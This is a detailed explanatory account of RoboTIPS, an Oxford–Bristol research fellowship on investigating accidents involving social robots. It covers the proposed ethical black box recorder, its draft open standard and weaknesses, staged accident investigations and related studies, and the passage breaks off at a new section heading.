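# RoboTIPS: the Oxford–Bristol fellowship on responsible robots, 2019–2024

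## How the fellowship came about, and what it promised

RoboTIPS was a five-year British research project on how to investigate accidents involving social robots, which are robots that work among people in everyday places. The project used the term broadly to include care robots, toys and driverless cars. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public research funder, paid for the project through a fellowship for Marina Jirotka, professor of human-centred computing at the University of Oxford. Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) and a co-founder of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory (BRL), was the co-investigator.

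When a robot harms someone at home, there is no established process for finding out why. Winfield's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (2019) introduced the project with an invented case. An elderly woman lives alone with a robot that fetches her drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor. The paramedics find the robot wandering around, apparently aimlessly, and it has raised no alarm. Doctors later notice bruises on her legs that are consistent with the robot having run into her. It may have knocked her over, or she may have fallen first and the robot made things worse. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for an answer, and the manufacturer might not have the tools or procedures to find one.

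No one knows how often such accidents happen. Winfield cited a list of serious accidents with industrial robots in the United States since the mid-1980s, and five known deaths involving driverless cars since 2016. He had almost no data on robots that interact directly with people, and cited a single reported incident with a security robot. The case for the project therefore rested on a plausible scenario and a comparison with aviation. Aviation investigators also study near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and Winfield noted that there is good evidence that reporting them improves safety. He believed RoboTIPS was the first project to study systematically how to investigate accidents with social robots.

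### Responsible innovation

Jirotka came to the problem through responsible innovation, which aims to make research benefit society by anticipating harms and involving the people it affects while a technology is still being developed. Her background was in requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a software system should do before it is built. In her profile on the RoboTIPS website, she describes developing a video-based method of observing people with the telecoms company BT, then working on eDiaMoND, a large e-science project where she became interested in collaboration and trust among clinicians and scientists. She later led a team at Oxford working on responsible innovation in several technologies.

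EPSRC had formally committed to the idea in October 2013, after four years of preparation, according to *The UK Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council’s Commitment to a Framework*. EPSRC asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA). Anticipating means describing the effects their work might have, intended or not, without claiming to predict them. Reflecting means asking what the research is for, and what the researchers are assuming or do not know. Engaging means opening these questions to wider debate, and acting means letting the answers change the direction of the research.

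Anyone trying to anticipate the effects of a care robot's data recorder, for example, would soon see that a device meant for accident investigators also records a frail person at home all day. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an early paper to describe such a recorder, left the privacy of its data for further research. On reflection, the designers might also wonder whether manufacturers would use the logs mainly to blame users. They could discuss both worries with residents and carers, and then change what the recorder stores. That last step is the easiest to skip, and Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Robot Ethics* stresses that consulting people and anticipating outcomes are not enough unless the results influence what developers build.

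EPSRC does not prescribe how researchers should do these four things. It says that detailed consideration may be premature or unwarranted in some areas and may be required in others. RoboTIPS was partly an attempt to provide a worked example. In its announcement of the award, the University of Oxford (*Marina Jirotka awarded an Established Career Digital Economy Fellowship by EPSRC*) said the main challenge was to make responsible innovation part of developers' everyday practice and to create "positive cases" of it.

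### The flight recorder and the case for governance

Winfield came from engineering, with a doctorate in digital communications. He co-founded and led a communications company, and moved to UWE in 1992. Before RoboTIPS he had co-written the five *Principles of Robotics* that carry EPSRC's name, and he chaired the group drafting a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

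In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, published in July 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box (EBB). An earlier EPSRC grant supported part of the work.

The argument, restated later in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), starts from the fact that every robot collects sensor data, runs some internal decision process on it and sends commands to its motors. A person who arrives after an accident can see at most the results of those commands. To find out why the robot moved as it did, an investigator needs a record of what it sensed and decided. Nobody can say who should answer for the harm without knowing what caused it, so Winfield and Jirotka treated the recorder as an essential part of establishing responsibility. They also predicted that the public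 would be unlikely to trust robots that lacked this kind of transparency.

The point about evidence is much the stronger of the two, though Winfield overstated it. In a blog post also titled *The case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2017) wrote that proper investigation would be "impossible" without the device, although investigators can also use evidence such as witnesses, photographs and bruises. A year later he and Jirotka wrote more cautiously that a recorder would greatly help investigators without guaranteeing an answer. But while in 2017 he wanted manufacturers to fit recorders "as standard", by the launch of RoboTIPS he wanted the law to require them in all robots and some AI systems.

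The word "ethical" in the recorder's name has two possible explanations. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, the recorder stores the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", a component that weighs the consequences of possible actions against a set of ethical rules. An investigator could then trace exactly where the robot's moral reasoning went wrong. Hardly any robot has such a component, and in 2018 Winfield and Jirotka still classed ethical governors as basic research. They called the device an ethical black box because people already call flight recorders black boxes, and this one would support the ethical governance of robots. On that reading, the device makes sense even for a machine with no moral reasoning, such as a toy.

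Winfield and Jirotka's next paper, *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (2018), uses "ethical governance" to mean the procedures, culture and values that lead designers and their employers to behave well. They complained that practice had not kept up with principles. An informal survey had found ten sets of principles for robotics and AI by December 2017, seven of them from that year, but there was still little evidence that anyone was practising good governance.

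Winfield and Jirotka's remedy was a roadmap in which ethical principles lead to standards and standards lead to regulation. For example, ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, rests on the principle that such robots must be safe. Most standards are voluntary, but a regulator can refuse a licence to a system that fails one, and a government can make compliance a condition of its purchasing contracts. Responsible innovation supports all three stages of the roadmap, and accident investigation belongs near the regulatory end. They argued that people trust airliners because of strict certification and because investigators work in public view when something goes wrong. They suggested that driverless cars should have a regulator like the Civil Aviation Authority and an equivalent of Britain's air accident investigators.

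They proposed five "pillars" for companies. A company should publish a code of conduct and give staff a way to raise concerns, train everyone in ethics and responsible innovation, assess the ethical risks of every new product, show outsiders how it does these things, and sincerely value doing them. They conceded that the last is hard to demonstrate.

The paper's evidence about trust is at most suggestive. It cites European surveys in which the share of people with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the 2014 survey, 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those without. Experience with robots might increase trust, or people who already like robots might seek them out. The surveys didn't test whether a recorder or a public inquiry would make people trust robots more. For that, the paper relies on an analogy with aviation,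 where recorders are used alongside decades of certification and regulation, so it is hard to know how much of the trust is due to the recorders.

The paper also says that examining a trained neural network to see why it made a particular decision is "more or less impossible", and suggests avoiding the problem by using other kinds of AI. It does not pursue the difficulty this creates for the recorder. In a robot that does run on a neural network, an EBB could show the network's inputs and outputs, but an investigator would still have to infer how the network got from one to the other.

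### The grant

The award was an Established Career Fellowship within EPSRC's Digital Economy theme. *Sustainable and Equitable Digital Society Priorities* (Raikova, 2020) describes the theme as research where computing meets the social sciences, which focuses on users and preferably involves them. After a refresh in 2020, the theme's priorities included "Trust, Identity, Privacy and Security" (TIPS) and four others on content, the data economy, sustainability and equality. The fellowship predates that list, but Oxford's announcement had already placed RoboTIPS "in the context of trustworthy and secure technologies".

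A fellowship of this kind supports a senior researcher and the team he or she assembles. EPSRC's slides on its funding types give a rough idea of what the money covers. For a scheme that appears closely related, they list equipment, consumables, access to facilities and training. EPSRC pays 80% of the full economic cost, which includes the university's overheads as well as the direct costs of the research.

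The grant reference was EP/S005099/1. Both the RoboTIPS website and UWE Bristol's *RoboTIPS Responsible Robots for the Digital Economy* give the grant's term as March 2019 to February 2024. The project's own pages do not give the amount of the award. Jirotka was responsible for directing the project, and Winfield for developing the recorder and a system to explain a robot's behaviour.

Bristol Robotics Laboratory names five industry partners: Consequential Robotics, Designability, Open Bionics, Reach Robotics and a firm listed as "NNT Group", which may be a misspelling of NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company. Designability is a charity that designs equipment for disabled people, and Open Bionics makes prosthetic arms. Consequential Robotics and Reach Robotics made small robots for companionship and play. None of these four made cars, although driverless cars were one of the three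 settings in which the project planned to stage accidents. The laboratory does not describe what any of the partners would contribute.

### The promises

Oxford's announcement listed four things that Jirotka's team would develop, including a "grounded approach" to responsible innovation for digital technology. "Grounded" probably means that the researchers would base their guidance on how developers work. To do this, they would need to conduct interviews and observe work in robotics companies and laboratories before writing any advice.

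The team also promised developers of autonomous systems practical methods for designing accountable technologies. A company designing a care robot should therefore have received something it could use, such as a specification of what the robot must log or a procedure for deciding who may read the log after an accident.

The fellowship also promised, more ambitiously, new modes of accountability and new concepts of liability for "collectives of both human and robot agent". In Winfield's invented case, the manufacturer, the supplier of the sensors in the flat, the person who set up the robot and the robot's own software might all have contributed to the injury. A new concept of liability would have to cover how to divide responsibility among them. The project website similarly promises models for distributing responsibility "between people, institutions and computational agents". This seems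 to conflict with the 2018 paper, in which Winfield and Jirotka state that an AI cannot itself be responsible. The two are compatible if the models trace a robot's causal part in an accident and leave the blame with people, but neither the announcement nor the website states this explicitly.

The remaining output was to be the EBB itself, as a first concrete example of a digital technology developed through responsible innovation. It is hard to test whether it would be the "first", but we can check whether the team built a recorder and whether people outside the team changed its design. The University of Oxford's project page, *RoboTIPS*, still listed the same four outputs after new researchers had joined in 2021.

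On its website, the RoboTIPS team also promised a "Responsibility Toolkit" for developers and policymakers, which suggests guides and exercises that a team without an ethicist could use. The toolkit would come with a "Trust Rights and Relational based approach", which the site doesn't explain. The team also planned "speculative re-imaginings" of institutions, technologies and policies. In a workshop of this type, engineers and officials might suppose that a national robot accident board already exists, then work out whom it answers to and whether it can compel a manufacturer to hand over data. Such exercises can reveal problems before anyone drafts a law, but they are hard to evaluate because the stated goal was to foster an appreciation of the issues.

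According to the project website, the team saw the EBB as one part of a process of reconciliation and did not expect it to supply "the answer" to what went wrong. The aim was to keep a single accident from putting people off social robots in general, much as air accident inquiries reassure passengers enough to keep flying. But an honest inquiry will sometimes conclude that a robot should not be in anyone's home, and an investigator whose job includes protecting public acceptance has a reason to avoid saying so. The aviation comparison holds only if the investigators are independent of the industry. Winfield and Jirotka had recognised this when they wrote that the public must see such inquiries as impartial.

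A year into the grant, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, gave a much shorter list of key aims: to specify an EBB for social robots, and to show how investigators might use one after an accident. The narrower focus is unsurprising, since they were writing for a human-robot interaction conference. These two promises are also the easiest for an outsider to check.

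## The Oxford and Bristol team, and its work on guidance and governance

According to the RoboTIPS team page, Jirotka's group at Oxford studied what the recorder needed to do and dealt with responsibility, law and policy, while Winfield's group in Bristol built the recorders. The split was not strict, as Bristol also hosted the first staged accident in July 2022, in which volunteers acted out an accident with a care robot for two investigators to reconstruct. The second took place in Oxford in June 2023, according to the news page of RoboTIPS (2025).

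Helena Webb, a social scientist who had worked with Jirotka since 2014, did the early fieldwork. She asked robotics professionals and others what they would need from a recorder, and discussed its design and policy implications with people it might affect. She also led a role-play study of witness interviews. She left Oxford in summer 2021 and later joined the University of Nottingham, but returned to take part in the Oxford staging.

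Pericle Salvini, who had managed RoboLaw, an EU project on the law and ethics of robotics, joined that summer. Salvini took on the conceptual and policy work and helped develop the staged accidents. Keri Grieman, a lawyer from Ontario who was writing a doctorate on regulating AI, joined in the autumn to work on responsibility and adaptive regulation. Both worked with Jirotka, who also directed Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute (RTI), where Salvini was a senior researcher.

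In Bristol, Katie Winkle helped implement the recorder before she left for a research post at KTH in Stockholm. Anouk van Maris, whose doctorate was on ethical concerns about social robots, also worked on the recorder and helped design and run the staged accidents. Another research fellow joined part-time in October 2022 to implement the recorder and check that it met the group's draft standard. This was probably Nicola Webb, who is a different person from Helena Webb.

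Several people from neighbouring groups contributed. Lars Kunze led a cognitive robotics group at Oxford, and the Responsible Technology Institute's *Team* page lists him as technical lead. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham brought knowledge of how safety investigators work. Daniel Omeiza, a doctoral student with RoboTIPS funding, studied how driverless cars should explain themselves.

RoboTIPS does not appear to have published how the pandemic or staff changes affected its schedule. The first pilot of a staged accident took place in April 2022, more than three years into a five-year grant. The closure of universities in 2020 and Helena Webb's departure a year later may partly explain the timing. But the team needed a working recorder first, so it may never have planned to run the pilot much earlier.

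### Guidance for designers

The team also wanted designers to find problems before an accident, and one method it tried was ethical risk assessment. In an ordinary risk assessment, assessors list the ways a product could injure someone, judge how serious each risk is and propose design changes. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, extended this to psychological, social and environmental harm. They started from BS 8611, a British standard that lists 20 ethical hazards.

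Their first subject was RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, an internet connection and a chatbot. Parents can watch, listen and speak through it. Winfield and colleagues identified 13 hazards and rated four of them as high risks:

- The child cannot tell whether the bear is acting alone or a parent is listening.
- Parents come to rely on the bear to mind the child.
- Hackers take control of it.
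- Nobody can investigate an accident because the bear keeps no log.

They thought the danger of parents relying on the bear was serious enough to remove its child-minding function. They also rated the missing log as a high risk, which is unsurprising because they invented the EBB. They recommended adding one that stores the last few hours of data inside the toy. They did not list the EBB as a privacy hazard, though it seems an obvious one because it would keep hours of data from a child's bedroom.

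They then assessed Purrble, a real plush toy for children who have trouble managing their emotions. It vibrates like a racing heart until the child strokes it enough to calm it. Each stroke adds one point towards calm, and turning the toy upside down takes away 20. Purrble has no network connection and stores no data, so the group found no privacy hazards. The group did find 12 other hazards, seven of them psychological. A child might come to depend on the toy so much that losing it causes the distress it is meant to relieve, or classmates might treat the toy as a sign of mental illness. The risk to family relationships could range from low to high, depending on the household.

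The exercise raised plausible worries that a conventional safety check would probably miss, including some not in BS 8611. But the ratings are subjective. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that hazards such as overtrust have no agreed measures, and advised designers to consult users and psychologists instead of relying on their own judgement. The ratings in this exercise came from the 11 co-authors, two of whom had previously published research on Purrble. Nobody has yet compared toys designed with and without such an assessment, so we don't know whether it prevents harm.

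A robot is harder to assess if its independence changes while it is working. Engineers call this changing independence "variable autonomy". A care robot might only remind one person to take their medicine, but move around the house to help someone with dementia, and it might need to do more as that person's condition worsens. After an accident, an investigator would need to know who or what was in control at the time. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues reviewed the research on variable autonomy in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (2024). They collected 732 papers through database searches and citations, then narrowed them to 42, partly by favouring prominent journals and highly cited work.

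The field lacked a common vocabulary, and the thirty papers that defined the idea used six different terms for it. Reinmund and colleagues proposed a single definition of it as a way for people and robots to interact in which the robot's level of autonomy varies during operation as the context changes. They then sorted the systems by who starts a change in autonomy, what it affects, when someone decides on it and what triggers it.

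These choices affect responsibility. If designers fix in advance which parts of a task the robot will do alone, everyone knows who is supposed to be in control. This suits regulated or dangerous work, but the robot can't adapt to surprises. If the robot or its operator can change the arrangement at any moment, the robot may hand control to someone who has stopped paying attention.

There was little evidence on how people cope with such robots. Half of the 28 experiments took place in virtual environments, and most of the rest used artificial settings such as indoor obstacle courses. Eleven experiments used students from the researchers' own universities, and five used members of the research team. Search and rescue was the most common application, with 13 papers, followed by military uses, with nine. Reinmund and colleagues also found no qualitative research on people's experiences. This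 was partly because they excluded papers that did not discuss how to build such a system, but they did not know of any elsewhere either.

They ended with 11 design guidelines. Seven are about the research process:

- Choose a set of ethical principles.
- Decide what the robot is for.
- Identify the people it affects besides its users.
- Assess the ethical risks.
- Recruit representative participants.
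- Involve the people affected in designing the study.
- Evaluate the result with both established measures and interviews.

The other four are about the robot. They are meant to help designers think about who can change its autonomy, which control modes it offers, how flexible the changes are and what triggers them. For example, a robot that gives more help when its cameras detect that someone is struggling has to film that person at home.

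The process guidelines are more useful because a reviewer can check whether a team followed them. With "Match initiative to context", the designer must still work out how much initiative suits the context. Reinmund and colleagues argued that the guidelines are not speculative because other projects have already applied several of them. That shows the guidelines can be applied, but not that they lead to better robots.

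The team's digital card game runs in a web browser and was more accessible than a 36-page review, which a small robotics company is unlikely to read. RoboTIPS's *Responsible Robotics Framework* describes the game, whose cards ask developers questions in five categories: business, hardware, software, legal and general. The team wanted developers to consider social and legal problems early in development, and to do more than tick boxes.

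The team recruited roboticists to play the game and fill in an anonymous questionnaire. According to the programme from RoboTIPS (2024), Salvini was due to present preliminary findings at the project's showcase in June 2024, while the study was still running. Participants could use the game until the end of that year, and the team promised to release a revised version in March 2025. As of December 2026, neither the revised game nor a paper on the user study appears to have come out. A questionnaire like this could show whether volunteers found the game useful, but not whether they later built anything differently.

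### Human control and explanation

A common response to worries about automated decisions is to put a person in charge of the machine. Salvini, Reinmund and colleagues (2023), in *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, examined how this works in social care, aviation and road vehicles. The social care case drew on five months of fieldwork, and the other two on published sources.

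A local authority in England used software to search social workers' case notes for signs that older people were at risk of falling. A statistical model then estimated whether a fall risk would appear in each person's notes in the next nine months, rather than whether the person would fall. Call centre staff phoned people who scored above a certain level and offered them services such as exercise classes or a home safety check.

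UK data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The project team kept reminding one another that a person always chose the care. But the software had already determined who would get a phone call, and one practitioner thought that passing its list to the call centre was itself a decision.

The team considered having someone review each name on the list, or removing people who were dead, under 65 or in residential care. Both checks would catch people who should not have been on the list, but neither would find people at risk whom the model had missed. To find them, staff would have had to read thousands of people's notes, which was the work the software was supposed to save. Salvini and colleagues did not report how many people the model missed. They disclosed that the consultancy working on the project was paying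 part of the doctoral costs of Reinmund, who wrote this part of the paper. This makes the criticism more credible, since it does not favour the consultancy.

The aviation case was the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A faulty sensor caused MCAS, a program meant to prevent stalls, to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. For RoboTIPS, the case shows both the value and the limits of a recorder. Flight data showed that the plane's two sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees, even on the ground. But a flight recorder could not capture why Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor and left the program out of the manuals, or why the regulator had delegated so much of the certification to Boeing. Salvini and colleagues put much of the blame on these earlier decisions. The case also complicates the project's comparison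 with aviation, since Winfield and Jirotka had cited strict certification as a reason people trust airliners.

Drivers are supposed to supervise partly automated cars, and many of these cars check whether the driver is paying attention. But people buy these systems so that they can do less, and some trick the monitor. Salvini and colleagues cited tests by the American Automobile Association in which drivers could stay distracted for 5.65 minutes before a steering-wheel sensor alerted them, compared with 2.25 minutes for a camera. United Nations rules require monitoring in cars that can drive themselves under some conditions, but not in the category below. Salvini and colleagues worried that a manufacturer could avoid the rules by keeping an increasingly capable car in the lower category.

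They recommended assessing risks before a system goes into use, publishing the results and protecting whistle-blowers. Their own cases show that an assessment may achieve little on its own. The local authority assessed the risks before deployment but overlooked the people its model would miss, and Boeing's engineers assumed that the pilots would step in if MCAS failed.

People can supervise a machine better if they understand what it is doing, but explanations can also alarm them. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. On one ride of about four minutes, the car gave vague spoken explanations, such as that it was stopping for a "traffic sign". On another, it named cyclists, vans and red lights. One of its 22 specific explanations misidentified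 a car as a van, though this did not affect the driving. Passengers felt about equally safe on both rides, but only the specific explanations made them want to take control.

Omeiza and colleagues concluded that both types of explanation had a positive effect. Their experiment can't show this, because nobody took a ride without explanations, and they relied on earlier studies for that comparison. To generate an explanation, the software identified the features of the scene that most influenced a model's prediction of the car's next action, then turned them into a sentence. The explanations were better than a real car could produce, because the software used the simulator's perfect knowledge of the scene when the prediction was wrong, and the researchers edited some of the wording and timing afterwards.

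Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, added a ride with a perception error rate of 50% instead of 5%. Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the specific explanations revealed more errors. Omeiza and colleagues write in the abstract that vague explanations also made passengers feel less safe, but in the introduction they report no significant effect of specificity on perceived safety, so the result about errors is more reliable.

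However, it probably reports the same experiment as the 2023 study, so it isn't independent confirmation. The descriptions of the 39 participants match exactly, including the six who had used a headset for driving before. The average safety ranks in the 2023 paper, 2.22 and 2.15, are also only possible if each passenger rated at least three rides.

The results leave RoboTIPS with a difficult choice about how much a robot should tell its users. Investigators want a detailed account of what the machine perceived, including its mistakes, but that account may frighten a passenger over an error that makes no difference. A robot could keep a full record for investigators and tell its users less, but they would then be less able to recognise when they should distrust it.

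Grieman worked on how the law can keep up with such machines. Grieman wrote the introduction to the paper on human involvement, and spoke at the 2024 showcase about "agile governance", meaning regulation that can adjust as a technology changes. The talk covered problems specific to technology and others common to all regulation, and drew on conversations with academics, officials, companies and the public. The Responsible Technology Institute reported that in 2022 the team presented the draft standard for the recorder to policymakers and held a forum at an Oxford policy event.

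### After the grant

The showcase took place at Christ Church, Oxford, on 28 June 2024, four months after the end of the grant. Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, argued in a recorded message that regulation was far behind the RTI's work. Jo-Ann Pattinson of the University of Leeds, a former litigation lawyer, discussed how far the common law's idea of responsibility would apply to social robots. Winfield presented the recorders and a tool for displaying their data, and Macrae reflected on the three staged investigations. Kunze, by then at UWE Bristol, described software that a robot uses to estimate the likely results of handling an object. Visitors could ask a robot what would happen if it took a certain action, why it had chosen a different one, and what might have happened otherwise. The day ended with a session on responsible robotics for young people.

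In February 2025 Winfield and Salvini presented a poster on the staged accidents at the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence in Paris, which about 600 people attended. The following month RoboTIPS was a finalist for Best Research Project (Impact) at the AI & Robotics Research Awards, held at the Royal Society in London. The award went to Lincoln Agri-Robotics, a farming robotics project, according to RAi UK (2025).

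The RTI has outlasted the fellowship, and in May 2026 it announced a workshop on responsible quantum computing. The current roles of the team's leading members are harder to establish. An undated profile, *Professor Marina Jirotka*, lists her as the RTI's director and co-lead of PARIS-DE, a project on the digital economy and the planet's limited resources. The RTI's *Team* page listed Salvini as research lead in 2024. Winfield was still at UWE Bristol at the time of the showcase.

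## The ethical black box and its draft standard

The EBB keeps a timestamped log of what a robot sensed, decided and did. The design in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) stores the sensor readings, the decisions (ideally with the reasons for them), the target position that the control software set for each actuator, such as a wheel motor, and the position the actuator reached.

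An investigator can use these records to work backwards from an accident. Suppose a care robot drives into someone's legs. If the software sent a stop command and the wheels kept turning, the fault is probably in the motors. If the software sent a command to move forward, the investigator can look at that decision and the sensor readings behind it. The robot may have detected the person and kept moving, or its sensors may not have detected anyone.

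*Robot Accident Investigation* lists what a recorder should keep for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes compressed camera images, sound, joint positions, battery level, internet connection status and the robot's location in the home. Ideally the recorder would also keep the sound of each spoken command and the speech recogniser's transcript of it. An investigator could then tell whether the robot failed to recognise a command correctly or recognised it but failed to act on it.

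Data should flow only one way, from the robot to the recorder. If the recorder could send anything back, a bug in it might change how the robot behaves and cause an accident.

It can be hard to guarantee that a recorder sends nothing to the robot it records. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021) describes a test that Winfield ran in March 2021, when he was working from home and his robots were in the lab. He connected a recorder to a simulated e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, as it followed a black line. The recorder had to send the e-puck a request for data once a second, and the e-puck replied with its wheel angles, motor commands and readings from 11 sensors. Winfield thought that a recorder inside a robot would probably read the data more directly, but that an external one would work much like his test.

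Logging also uses computing power, and according to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), too much logging can hurt a robot's performance. The draft standard does not limit how much of the robot's processor or network the recorder may use.

Aircraft and cars have had similar devices for years. Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters and typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours of data. A car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. The EBB would also overwrite its oldest data, and *Robot Accident Investigation* describes it as a rugged unit that should survive an accident.

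By 2020 the team had settled on a reason for the name. A footnote in the same paper says that the box is ethical "because it would be unethical not to have one", and the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* gives much the same explanation. That is a judgement about people who deploy robots without a recorder, and it leaves open whether the recording itself is ethical, which is not obvious for a device that may film people at home.

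### Draft 0.1

Winfield and colleagues published a draft standard for the recorder in May 2022. They called it a Request for Comments, after the documents that set out the early internet's protocols, and it is free for anyone to use. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) describes the standard as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

Under the draft, a log contains three types of record:

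- One "meta data" record describes the robot. It gives the robot's name and manufacturer, and the contact details of a person responsible for it.
- One "data data" record describes the log, including how many records it holds and the times of the oldest and newest.
- Many "robot data" records hold the operational data. When the log is full, the recorder goes back to the start and overwrites the oldest one.

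Each record is a list of fields, and each field starts with a four-character label. These fields come from the paper's example of a robot data record, for a simple wheeled robot:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time on the recorder's clock |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| irSe | 006:0.23 | Reading from infrared sensor 6 |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Code for the decision, and the reason |

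Here code 20 means the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. Sensors 6 and 7 gave different readings from the other six, which fits an obstacle on one side. But the example gives only the actual wheel angles, not those the software commanded, so an investigator could not check whether they matched.

The draft sets no minimum size for a log, and its example log contains 400 records. At one record a second, the rate in Winfield's test, 400 records would cover 6 minutes 40 seconds, and a full day would need 86,400. The draft's suggested default for movement and short-range sensors is slower, at one record every two seconds, or 43,200 a day. The recorder might save camera images every ten seconds, and it would log users' commands as they happened.

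A few minutes of data would be useless in the case that started the project. *Robot Accident Investigation* works through the story of the woman who fell at home, and its investigators have 24 hours of data. They need the long record because the robot had been losing its connection to the home's sensors on and off all day. The robot was also still moving when the paramedics arrived. A plane's recorder normally stops soon after a crash, but a robot like this one would keep recording and could erase its record of the accident before anyone saved the log. The draft has no rule for freezing the log when something goes wrong.

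Storage should not be a problem. In one of the draft's examples, each camera image takes 307,200 bytes. One image every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or twice that in the text format the draft uses for images, and a cheap memory card can hold either amount. The slow default recording rate is more of a problem, because a robot moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre between records, and a person can fall in less time than that.

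### Weaknesses of the draft

Grieman (2022) wrote in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents* that the team built the recorder to keep all the information a robot acts on, which could include voices, images or even brainwaves. But the only operational field the draft standard requires is the time on the robot's own clock, so a manufacturer could comply with a log that contains dates, times and almost nothing else.

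Some flexibility makes sense, because a toy without a camera has no images to store. But the draft could have required a field for every sensor and actuator a robot has. It could also have required a record of the robot's decisions, which are the main thing an investigator can't get from a witness. Manufacturers who log decisions can choose their own codes, and the draft doesn't require them to publish a key, so an investigator might find that the robot took decision 20 and have to ask the company what that was.

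The draft also contains mistakes that a programmer would have to correct before using it. The example above omits the robot's clock time, one of the few things the draft requires. Another example is dated 20 April 2022 but gives 1 May 2022 as the date of the newest record in the log.

The checksum errors matter more. A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a record, which anyone can recalculate later to check whether the record has changed. The draft gives its length as four characters in one place and eight hexadecimal characters in another, then specifies a 64-bit code, which would take 16 hexadecimal characters. Two companies could both follow the draft and produce logs that fail each other's checks.

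Winfield and colleagues define the EBB as a system for "securely recording" data, but they specify a non-cryptographic checksum. This will detect accidental damage, such as a failing memory chip, but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. After a serious accident, the manufacturer or operator may have access to the log and a reason to change it. A digital signature would make tampering much harder, provided they could not access the signing key. The team left the hardware for later, and the draft does not cover encryption or who may open the log.

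The team also wanted users to be able to ask a robot "why did you just do that?" and get a simple answer. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues planned a system for this in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* (2019). Winfield and colleagues list this ability among the benefits of a standard recorder, but concede in a footnote that it breaks the one-way rule, because the robot's control system would have to read its own log. A separate device, such as a tablet, could avoid this by answering questions from a copy of the log, but the draft does not propose one.

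Privacy is the draft's largest gap. Winkle and colleagues expected the log to include video from the robot, recordings of people's voices and data from sensors around the home. They asked how much of people's interaction with a robot it needs to contain, which the draft does not specify. Sound and images are optional, and overwriting limits how long they last. These choices help a little, though the draft does not present them as privacy measures, and it has no rules on consent, visitors or deleting data. A longer log helps investigators but reduces the privacy of the person living with the robot. This conflict is greatest for a robot whose main job is conversation, and the Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD* describes a related project to apply the recorder to dialogue between people and robots.

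### What the team built

In 2020 the team planned two model recorders, one in hardware and one in software. The project's industrial partners would base their own versions and trials on them, and the team would publish the designs and code as open source.

Winfield began with the software, in what he called his first serious coding for 20 years. As he described in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), he set out to write a general Python module that would work on any robot. A developer would only need to supply a list of the data to log and a function to fetch them. Several labels from his test with an e-puck robot, such as irSe for the infrared sensors, reappeared in the draft standard a year later.

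By May 2022 the team had built and tested recorders for the e-puck and for MiRO, a small animal-like robot from Consequential Robotics, one of the industrial partners. A Pepper robot with a recorder took part in the staged accident that July, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

The last version was for a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer lift things. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a recorder that stored 12 values a second. Four were signals from the wearer's arm muscles and two were the resulting decisions to move the elbows. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A small computer in the exoskeleton sent the data over Bluetooth to a laptop, which saved them as a simple table.

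This was good enough for an experiment but fell far short of a flight recorder, because the log was on a separate machine and depended on a wireless link. The draft has no fields for muscle signals or torque, so a log in its format would have to record them in the spare fields it reserves for manufacturers. The team does not appear to have produced the rugged hardware unit it described in 2020.

The two people who investigated the exoskeleton accident in February 2024 found the raw data hard to understand. They suggested a tool that could plot values over time or play the recording back. The programme for the RoboTIPS showcase that June listed Winfield to present an EBB visualisation tool. It isn't clear whether the team made it in response to the suggestion or had already started it.

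Winfield had promised further drafts of the standard, and the first draft contained a promise of a library of open-source examples. As of December 2026, neither appears to have come out. RoboTIPS's *Publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, lists no later version, and Winfield's later blog posts, up to *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI* (2025), don't announce a new draft or any code. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* describes a rival design, the "Robotic Black Box" by Mitrevski and colleagues, which has public code and can store its logs in a searchable database.

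No manufacturer appears to have adopted the EBB either. Tribonix, the company behind the exoskeleton, came closest by lending the machine and helping to stage the accident, though it was not one of the project's five original partners. Winfield and colleagues hoped companies would want the EBB because its data would help them find bugs and improve their robots. But a company can log data for debugging without adopting a shared format, and an open log might show that its product was at fault.

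### Other standards and the law

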